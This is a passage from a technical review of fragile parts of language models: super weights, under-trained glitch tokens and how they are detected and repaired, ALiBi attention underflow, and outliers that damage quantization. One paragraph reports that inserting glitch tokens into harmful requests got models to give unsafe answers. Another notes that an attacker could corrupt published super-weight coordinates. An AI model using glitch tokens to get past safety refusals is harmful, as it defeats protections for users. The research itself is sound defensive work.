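Removing the super weight shifted the model's predictions toward filler. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

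The last row of the table shows a test of whether the weight matters only because it creates the massive activation. Yu and colleagues report that restoring the activation recovered 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores in this condition match the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The other five scores give a recovery of about 31%. Most of the loss remains under either figure, so the weight also affects accuracy in another way, presumably by changing the same coordinate at every other token.

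Zeroing the weight cut the massive activation by 75%, but the attention sinks persisted. The remaining quarter may still be large enough to sustain them, since normalization gives nearly the same result for massive values of quite different sizes.

### The replication on ten models

Subramanian and colleagues first tested whether the positions depend on the prompt. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and noted which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared on all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent appeared on 63%, and 58 positions in all appeared at least once. The nine are therefore stable across passages, at least on encyclopedia text. The pruning test on OLMo-1B zeroed only two weights, so it does not establish whether all nine are critical.

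That test covered ten models, and the table groups them by how the researchers chose the weights. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Chosen by activation spikes* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
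| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| *Chosen by size* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
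| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663. OLMo-7B's rose by a factor of about 4,400, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice test only requires a model to rate the right answer as more likely than three others, which it can do even when it no longer writes sensible text. It may also matter that this experiment removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, while Yu and colleagues list four.

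### Why a scan for large weights misses them

Subramanian and colleagues may have removed the wrong weights in their test, so their null results cannot establish their conclusion that some language models have no super weights.

That explanation is much more likely for the Llama models. Llama-3-8B collapsed when the test used spike-based coordinates, and Llama-3.1-8B is its close successor. Oh and colleagues also broke much larger Llama models. They ran each model on the start-of-text token, found the five strongest coordinates inside one early feed-forward block, and zeroed the matching rows of the expanding matrices. This changed 0.0005% of the weights in Llama-3-8B and a smaller share in the others. Average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 123 in Llama-3-8B, from 5.4 to 7,707 in Llama-3-70B, and from 3.6 to 1,135 in Llama-3.1-405B.

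Gemma-2 does seem to be different. Oh and colleagues deleted both expanding matrices in the corresponding layer and saw no noticeable loss of performance. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each block as well as its input, so no single block can write an enormous value into the hidden state. Qwen2.5-1.5B has not had a second test like this, so it may have no super weight, or the size ranking may have missed one.

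A static scan that ranks weights by size cannot tell which ones are critical, because that depends on the input a weight receives when the model runs. The largest weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1.20 and removing it is harmless, while the largest in OLMo-1B, which does have super weights, is only 0.83. In Yu and colleagues' control, removing 7,000 large weights together did far less damage than removing a single super weight from the same model.

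Even a forward pass produces false candidates. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the spike method to *mixture-of-experts* models, which replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones (the experts) and send each token to only a few of them. Every model had candidates, but zeroing them made only Qwen3-MoE incoherent. Some spikes appeared with the demonstration prompt from the original code but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. Wesel suspects that spreading tokens across experts usually stops any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that how Qwen3-MoE balances load lets its experts specialise more. Nobody has tested this by training models both ways. For now, the only way to confirm a super weight is to remove it and test the model.

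### Combining weights with gradients

Another way to look for critical parameters uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the model's prediction error ℓ changes as a weight θ changes. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply the two:

$$\text{score}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −θ, so the score is a linear estimate of how much the error would rise. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 scores 1. A weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.01 scores 0.02, and so does a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of −2. Ranking by size alone would put the second weight first, and ranking by gradient alone would tie the first and third.

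Datta and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring weights in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B and tested the models on coding, arithmetic and common sense. Zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought Llama-3.2-3B close to zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by value alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. With 8,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name endlessly. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the models unaffected by removing the two largest weights, so a model can pass that test and still be very fragile.

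The theory behind the score does not fully explain the experimental results. It holds only for small proportional changes, and zeroing a weight is a 100% change. It also predicts that removing the weights with the most negative scores should reduce the error, but removing them ruined the models too. The score is better treated as a marker of sensitive weights than as a prediction of what happens when they are removed.

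These weights are probably different from super weights. There are thousands of them, mostly in the last layers, and the method selects different ones depending on which task's data is used to compute the gradients. An inspector using this method would have to decide in advance which abilities to protect.

### Repairing the damage by another route

*Superweight Surgery*, an experiment run on a laptop, tested whether a model can recover from losing a super weight without having it restored. Zeroing one of OLMo-1B's two super weights raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", which it then repeated.

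The repair froze every existing weight and added a trainable vector to the row of the down-projection that had held the super weight. Training the vector for 400 steps moved the damaged model's predictions back towards those of the intact model. Perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan. The patch reversed 92.7% of the increase in average log-loss, but perplexity was still 45% higher than in the intact model.

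Training apparently repaired the model through many small changes across a row of more than 8,000 entries, rather than by simply restoring the missing number. Keeping only the 16 largest entries of the patch made performance much worse. The write-up also reports that the patch points in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is weaker evidence, since the patch had to make up for one missing entry and had no reason to resemble the whole row.

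This result comes from one weight in one small model, and the training and test text came from the same collection. It still suggests that a patch can take over the weight's function, even though the model as trained cannot do without that weight. Training the patch required an intact copy of the model, so the method can repair known damage but would not help someone who has only the broken file.

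### Fragility and present failure

Zeroing a super weight proves that the weight matters, but the released model has the weight in place and works. Llama-7B's perplexity of 5.67, for example, was measured with its super weight intact. Removing the weight did not make a failure rarer in any of these experiments. Yu and colleagues found that enlarging the super weight raised Llama-7B's average score slightly, from 70.12 to 70.51. Three other models gained 0.10 points or less. Yu and colleagues chose the multiplier that scored best on the same tests, so gains this small may be luck.

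A super weight makes a model fragile, because damaging or corrupting that one weight can break the model. A random memory error is an unlikely cause, since a single flipped bit has roughly a one in seven billion chance of landing in Llama-7B's super weight. Random errors in other sensitive weights can still break a model, though. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes trials that flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. The model collapsed in some trials, and replaying the faults one at a time revealed single bits that could cause collapse alone. An attacker who can write to a model's memory could target a super weight directly, since Yu and colleagues published the coordinates. Careless compression is a more ordinary danger, because rounding or pruning affects many weights at once.

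Retraining can also damage a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only OLMo-1B's 100 top-ranked weights and froze the rest, its ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, and training the top 8,192 was no better. Training 4,096 random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.18%, though they ran that control only once. Most of the 8,192 top-ranked weights cannot be super weights in the strict sense, so the result concerns a wider group of sensitive positions.

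If a copy of a model has a corrupted super weight, it already fails, and anyone could notice this from a single prompt without examining the weights.

Fragility can also change while ordinary performance stays the same. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with and without a procedure that randomly switches off weights in the critical rows, less and less often as training proceeds. The two versions scored almost equally on five tests, 76.4 with the procedure and 76.1 without it. After the researchers zeroed the top three rows in each expanding matrix, the version trained with the procedure still scored 72.7, while the other fell to 40.3. The benefit was much smaller with another common fine-tuning method (47.7 against 40.4), so the procedure is not a dependable cure. Tests of normal behaviour would not reveal such differences in fragility.

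## Under-trained tokens and other local defects behind erratic output

An *under-trained token* affects a model only when a text contains it, whereas a super weight affects every text the model processes. When the token appears, the model may misread it, fail to repeat it or start writing nonsense. *Glitch token* is a looser term for any vocabulary entry that triggers such behaviour, whatever the cause. The link between weights and behaviour is closer for under-trained tokens than for massive activations or super weights, mainly because researchers know how the defect arises.

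### How a vocabulary acquires unused entries

Most tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with a vocabulary of single bytes or characters. It finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a sample that is smaller than the model's training text and drawn from different sources. A string common in that sample gets its own entry, even if the training text never contains it.

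A single document can add under-trained tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one file, which repeated a run-together piece of placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Other tokens are left over from merging. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of " includ" in the Qwen tokenizers, which rarely appears by itself once " include" and " including" have their own tokens. Vocabularies also contain reserved placeholders and bytes that valid text never uses.

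### What training does to an unused embedding

A model needs one matrix to look up its input tokens and another to score the possible next tokens. In an *untied* model these are separate. A row of the input matrix then gets a learning signal only when its token occurs in the current batch of text. If the token never occurs, weight decay is the only thing that changes the row. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, its value after t steps is

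$$e_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, e_0$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003, weight decay of λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, it keeps its small random starting value. In both cases, the later layers have never been trained to process it.

The output matrix behaves differently, because every row changes at every step. If the final hidden state is h and the model gives token v the probability p, plain gradient descent changes that token's row by

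$$\Delta w_v = -\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where y is 1 if v is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, the change always points away from h. All unused tokens move away from the same hidden states, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. A *tied* model uses one matrix for both jobs, so its unused entries share a direction but need not be short.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

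Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of their embeddings were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, although Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they were the shortest. A comment on the post suggests that this pattern came from GPT-2's tied embeddings, where the output side shapes the rows of unused tokens.

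When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to similar requests by saying it could not hear, spelling out unrelated words or insulting the user ("You're a jerk"). Its answers to the same prompt sometimes varied even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

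They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every entry in the vocabulary and gave the few thousand doubtful ones to ChatGPT as well. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were confusing fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics", and about 133 caused stranger behaviour.

Readers traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens of thousands of times, so their names appeared often enough to get vocabulary entries. The developers presumably filtered most of these comments out of the model's training text.

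### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this explanation into a search method. They first set aside entries that stand for incomplete characters or that the tokenizer can never produce from text, then scored the rest. For untied models, the score is the length, or norm, of the entry's input embedding, and low values are suspicious.

Tied models need a reference. Land and Bartolo took a set of entries known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and averaged their rows to get a vector u. The score of entry i, with row E, is its cosine distance from u:

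$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A score near 0 means that the entry points the same way as the unused ones.

In the final step, Land and Bartolo tested behaviour by putting each token from the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary into three prompts that should make any normal model repeat it. One prompt describes a device that echoes its input and gives many examples, another asks what the token means, and the third repeats the token nine times, far fewer than the hundreds of repetitions that create false attention sinks. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

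The example below uses invented numbers for an untied model with only eight entries.

| Entry | Embedding norm | Highest probability of repetition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "tion" | 1.12 | | not flagged |
| " the" | 1.05 | | not flagged |
| " river" | 0.98 | | not flagged |
| " Tuesday" | 0.93 | | not flagged |
| " marmalade" | 0.74 | | not flagged |
| "ysics" | 0.31 | 0.96 | flagged, then cleared |
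| " TheNitrome" | 0.06 | 0.004 | confirmed |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.04 | 0.0002 | confirmed |

A cut-off of 0.5 flags the last three entries. The inspector then gives the model a prompt such as "The same phrase, over and over: SolidGoldMagikarp SolidGoldMagikarp SolidGoldMagikarp" and measures the probability of another copy. "ysics" is rare, but the model can repeat it, so it passes the test.

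### How many candidates were real

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 models they tested.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed, out of those tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium / XL | 50,257 | 49 / 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | 50,295 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B / Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 10 / 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 of 993 |
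| Llama 2 7B / 70B | 32,000 | 20 / 32 of 639 |
| Mistral 7B / Mixtral 8x7B | 32,000 | 53 / 44 of 637 |
| Rakuten 7B | 48,000 | 66 of 957 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 128 of 968 |
| Yi 9B | 64,000 | 245 of 1,278 |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 of 1,280 |
| StableLM2 12B | 100,288 | 138 of 1,997 |
| Llama 3 8B / 70B | 128,256 | 556 / 462 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 of 2,968 |
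| Command R / R+ | 255,029 | 306 / 75 of 5,012 |
| Gemma 2B / 7B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 800 of 5,117 |

The counts fit the explanation that more tokens fail when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo borrowed that tokenizer but trained on different text, and 178 failed. GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, both have more failing tokens than GPT-2. The tokenizer is not the only factor, though, since Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share one and the 2B model has four times as many confirmed failing tokens.

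OLMo's developers also publish its training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the embedding scores more strictly, against how often each token occurred in training. The two correlated strongly. They then ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable entries, and 191 failed. The 993 entries with the lowest norms included 175 of these failures, or 92%, while a random selection of that size would have included about four. (The number found varied from 175 to 179 depending on the score used.) More than 80% of the 993 entries passed the test, so the norm helps narrow down which entries to test, but those entries still need testing.

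The score also depends on how the developers trained the model. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay applies only to weights that the current step uses, so unused embeddings are short but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix to find its unused tokens.

### High norms in gpt-oss

Searching only for low-norm embeddings would miss many of the troublesome tokens in gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 embeddings with a norm near 2. Nearly all belonged to reserved tokens or bytes that do not occur in valid text, so they matter little in practice. The troublesome tokens often had norms of around 200, about as large as those of common English words.

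Many of these entries are Chinese advertisements for lotteries and pornography. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) counts more than 1,600 Chinese entries of three or more characters in the GPT-4o family's vocabulary and reports that polluted entries are widespread. Others are words from languages with little text online. GPT-5 shares this vocabulary, and when Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". Finke also asked several models to translate the 50 Chinese entries with the highest norms. The GPT-5 and gpt-oss models recognised some and failed on others, while Claude 4 answered correctly every time.

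Finke does not settle why these norms are high. The models could translate some of the strings, so they had probably seen them in training, and "rarely seen" may describe these entries better than "never seen". One commenter also warned that a norm depends on many factors besides frequency, including whether the embeddings are tied and how weight decay works, and that interpreting low norms as a sign of disuse requires assumptions about both.

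The results differ for the output matrix. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, scored each vocabulary entry of gpt-oss-120b by summing the absolute values of its output row's components along the matrix's singular directions, which is another measure of the row's length. The average score was 9.95, but a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling strings scored about 0.87, close to the reserved tokens at 0.63. The same kind of entry can therefore have a long input row and a short output row, so a scan should cover both matrices.

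Miyashita flagged the 9,819 vocabulary entries (4.88%) that scored more than two standard deviations below the average. One of them was a glitch token well known to Japanese users. Miyashita recommends that developers analyse the output matrix in this way before every release, but did not measure how many flagged entries misbehave or how many misbehaving entries the score misses. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring entries were mostly single characters and redundant entries, which Miyashita does not regard as classic glitch tokens.

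### Behavioural searches and repairs

Other methods rely more on the model's behaviour. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for clusters of suspicious embeddings and queries the model about them. It reports a precision of up to 99.44% but an average recall of 63.20%, so it missed more than a third of the bad tokens. *GlitchMiner* (2024) drops the assumption that bad tokens cluster and searches for tokens that make the model very uncertain about what comes next.

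In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens. A model can fail to count the letters in an ordinary token, so these figures do not mean that glitch tokens have become more common since Land and Bartolo's estimate of 0.1% to 1%.

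The repair changes how text is tokenized and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a known bad token appears, a lookup table replaces it with several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average. Because the text and the weights stay the same, the improvement must come from avoiding the bad token's entry. Deleting the tokenizer's rule for making a bad token worked less well, because other tokens may be built from that token. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

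Glitch tokens can also affect safety. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. After the repair, the rate for the same text was 6.1%.

### Why the link is close

An under-trained token has its own row in the embedding matrix, and the failure appears when the text contains that token. An inspector can therefore test whether an anomaly in that row is linked to the failure, using thousands of other rows in the same model as controls. A property of the whole model, such as its largest activation, gives only one data point per model.

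Tang and colleagues compared their repair with GlitchEdit, an earlier method that rewrites the embeddings of bad tokens, and found that GlitchEdit fixed 58% of failures on average. Changing the structure therefore made a failure rarer, which is evidence the super-weight experiments lack. But the norm is low because the token received little training, and lengthening the vector alone would not make it represent the token's meaning, so the result does not show that a small norm is harmful in itself.

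A wrong flag is easy to correct, because a few short prompts are enough to show that the token works normally. But the result applies only to that token. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens, and this count is almost no help in predicting how the model handles text that contains none of them.

### Attention heads that lose distant tokens

Another local defect comes from the arithmetic of attention. BLOOM, MPT and some other models encode word order with *ALiBi* (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For a query at position i and a key at position j, head h uses

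$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m_h\,(i-j)$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each head has its own fixed slope m, so some heads concentrate on nearby tokens and others can look further back.

Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, point out that at long distances the resulting weights become too small for computers to represent. The attention block exponentiates each score, and in a common 16-bit format the exponential of anything below about −92 becomes exactly zero, which is called *underflow*. The distances they list are based on a slightly earlier point, about −87, where numbers start to lose precision. If the query and key contribute nothing to the score, BLOOM-560M's steepest head (m = 0.71) reaches that point after 124 tokens and its flattest (m = 0.0039) after 22,358. A head limited to 124 tokens leaves out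 88% of the token pairs in a 2,048-token text.

Measurements on BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT confirmed that underflow occurs in released models. To test whether it does harm, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million weights, five for each design. One variant clamps the penalty just before it underflows. Another uses the logarithm of the distance, with slopes adjusted to match. The retrieval scores below, which range from 0 to 1, summarise accuracy at finding a passphrase at different distances. The other scores are benchmark results in per cent.

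| Test | Standard ALiBi | Clamped | Logarithmic, adjusted slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passphrase before filler text, within training length | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Same, beyond training length | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Passphrase inside a document, within training length | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Same, beyond training length | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Common sense | 49.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| Question answering | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
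| Language | 53.9 | 53.9 | 54.0 |

Clamping removes the underflow but changes almost nothing relative to the variation between runs. The logarithmic version greatly improves retrieval, but it also changes how every head treats distance. Logarithmic distances with the original slopes also prevent underflow, yet the score for finding a passphrase in a document longer than the training length fell from 0.13 to 0.06. The slopes and the scaling therefore seem to matter more than the underflow. The defect is real, but its measured harm is close to zero at this size, though larger models might respond differently. The benchmark scores also did not reflect the large differences in retrieval, so a good score would not rule out a serious retrieval weakness.

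BLOOM has another anomaly that could be mistaken for the same defect. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that 31% to 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models send most of their attention to the first token, and attributes this to steep ALiBi slopes. By the paper's own formula, however, the affected heads have the flattest slopes, so they are the last to suffer underflow. They may be ordinary attention sinks, which only heads with a weak distance penalty can maintain across a long text.

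## Outliers and the damage done by quantization

ALiBi heads lose distant tokens because a 16-bit format cannot store very small numbers. Many people run models in much coarser formats, using quantization to round a model's numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to store them to about a half or a quarter. Many models still work well after this, but some predict badly or write nonsense. The usual explanation is outlier features. The arithmetic behind this explanation is sound, and removing the outliers often helps, but measures of how extreme the outliers are can fail to predict which models degrade most.

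### How one large value ruins a row

The simplest method, *absmax* rounding, gives a row of numbers a single step size Δ, set by the row's largest entry. With 4-bit levels from −7 to 7,

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{7}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\Delta}\right)$$

With 4 bits, the levels run from −7 to 7, so in a row whose largest entry is 0.8, the step between levels is 0.11. Adding an entry of 40 raises the step to 5.7, and every entry smaller than 2.86 in magnitude then rounds to zero. With 8 bits, the levels run from −127 to 127, so the same outlier gives a step of 0.31.

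| Original entry | 4 bits, no outlier | 4 bits, with an entry of 40 | 8 bits, with an entry of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 |
| −0.50 | −0.46 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outlier itself comes through exactly, and its neighbours take the damage.

The harm an outlier does depends on which numbers share its rounding step. Some methods round only the weights, to save memory. Others also round the activations, so that the multiplications run at low precision, and they often give each token's hidden state its own step. An outlier feature is large at most tokens, so it makes the rounding coarser for most of the text. A massive activation does this for only one or a few tokens, unless all the tokens share a step.

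### The 8-bit failures of 2022

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) made the original case against outlier features in *LLM.int8()*. They rounded the weights and activations of five models to 8 bits and measured perplexity on web text.

| Rounding | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| One step per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
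| One step per token and per weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier coordinates kept in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

The largest model performed best without rounding, but rounding with a single step size for each matrix made it worse than a model a tenth of its size. Outlier features became widespread at about the model size where this damage appeared. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers containing them rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. A 6.7B model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates.

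Because the outliers occupy so few coordinates, Dettmers and colleagues could treat them separately. They used 16 bits for every coordinate containing a value of 6 or more, about 0.1% of the total, and rounded the rest. The damage disappeared, which is good evidence that the outlier coordinates caused it but doesn't show how. Keeping them in 16 bits lets the other values be rounded in finer steps, but it also avoids rounding the outliers themselves, and the model depends heavily on them. Zeroing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by 0.1%.

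The number of outlier features is not enough to predict the damage, even in this study. The 125M model had only one outlier feature by the study's definition, yet its perplexity more than tripled when it was quantized with one step size per matrix.

Model size alone does not explain why outliers appear. The shift near 6.7B parameters looks abrupt when plotted against model size, but gradual when plotted against perplexity. He et al. later trained 7B-parameter models on 6 billion tokens. Average kurtosis rose above 600 in the usual design but stayed below 10 in their redesigned block, which omits the usual normalization and matched the usual design's training loss.

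### Taking the outliers away

One way to remove outliers from a finished model is to rotate its hidden states. *QuaRot* (2024) describes multiplying each hidden state by a matrix that rotates it without changing its length, and building the reverse rotation into the weights. The unrounded model's output stays exactly the same, but its large values are spread across many coordinates. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a lone value of 40 becomes 4,096 values of size 40/√4,096, or about 0.6, which are too small to stand out.

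After this rotation, plain rounding to 8 or even 6 bits caused no loss of accuracy, and 4-bit rounding preserved 99% of the accuracy on a set of standard tasks. This is a cleaner test than most because the rotation changes the distribution of the model's values without changing its function. Outliers don't account for all of the damage at 4 bits, however. According to *OffQ* (2026), activations still vary widely after rotation, and rounding the weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all to 4 bits remains unreliable.

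Developers can also prevent outliers during training. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They replaced the usual optimizer, Adam, with the newer Muon, gave the normalization a single scale instead of one per coordinate, and added a learned projection after the embeddings. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit rounding, it averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes added a 2% training overhead.

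This shows that a model of useful size can do without outliers. It is weaker evidence that their absence improved the score, since Park and colleagues changed three parts of the recipe and any of them might help in some other way. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) has the same problem. It reports that a model with 1 billion weights stayed competitive with a 16-bit version when its weights and activations used only 4 bits each. The training penalised kurtosis, but it also simulated the rounding, and that alone teaches a model to tolerate rounding.

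A design change can also make outliers worse. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied an architecture in which each layer takes input from every earlier layer, in proportions that must sum to one. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the kurtosis of the hidden states from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers. Luo and colleagues then added a "null" option to both attention and the layer selection, so that the proportions assigned to real tokens or layers no longer had to sum to one. Across three models, average kurtosis fell by 95.90% and perplexity after 8-bit rounding by 82.00%. The result fits the view that sinks and outliers arise partly because an attention head has no other way to contribute nothing.

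### Does a bigger outlier mean more damage?

If outliers cause the damage, a measure of their size might predict how much quantization will harm a model. He et al. tested this by training models of 125 million weights in 15 ways, then rounding their weights and activations to 8 bits. The selection below includes models with *gated attention*, where a head can scale down its own output, and models trained with SOAP, an alternative to Adam. Some of the runs left out dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training.

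| Design and training | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual design, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Usual, no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Usual, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Usual, with SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention, no dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
| Redesigned block, with SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

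Low kurtosis goes with low damage here, and He and colleagues call the correlation strong, but it is much weaker among the models with high kurtosis. Quantization worsened perplexity by 47 points in the usual design, which had a kurtosis of 25.6, but by less than 4 points in gated attention, which had a kurtosis of 28.8. Raising the learning rate increased the kurtosis of the usual design but roughly halved its damage. These figures vary a lot with the text used to set the rounding ranges.

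### Six optimizers and a failed prediction

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction more stringently in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion weights with up to six optimizers, using only three for the largest model. At each size, they chose versions from each optimizer with the same validation loss, so the models were about equally good before rounding. They then rounded the weights and activations of every linear layer to 4 bits by the absmax method, with one step per row and no further correction. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 33%.

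| Optimizer | 125M | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shampoo | 45.68 | 53.93 | 55.65 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| AdamW | 45.15 | 49.23 | 55.17 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Scion | 46.04 | 49.80 | 52.14 | 53.74 | |
| PSGD | 47.39 | 50.09 | 54.01 | 52.11 | |
| SOAP | 46.35 | 49.08 | 50.91 | 46.22 | |
| Muon | 45.23 | 47.42 | 50.60 | 50.00 | 47.75 |

For each model, Vlassis and colleagues also computed kurtosis and the *max-to-median ratio*, the largest value in a hidden state divided by the median one. Shampoo's models had the highest ratios and Muon's had the lowest. But above 125 million weights, rounding damaged Shampoo's models the least at every size, and Muon's the most at three of the four sizes. Among the 760M models, neither measure correlated much with accuracy after rounding.

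The evidence for Muon's collapse is stronger than the evidence for Shampoo's lead. Shampoo leads AdamW, the standard version of Adam, by less than half a point at 500M and 760M. Its models also had the highest loss of the six after rounding at 125M and 500M.

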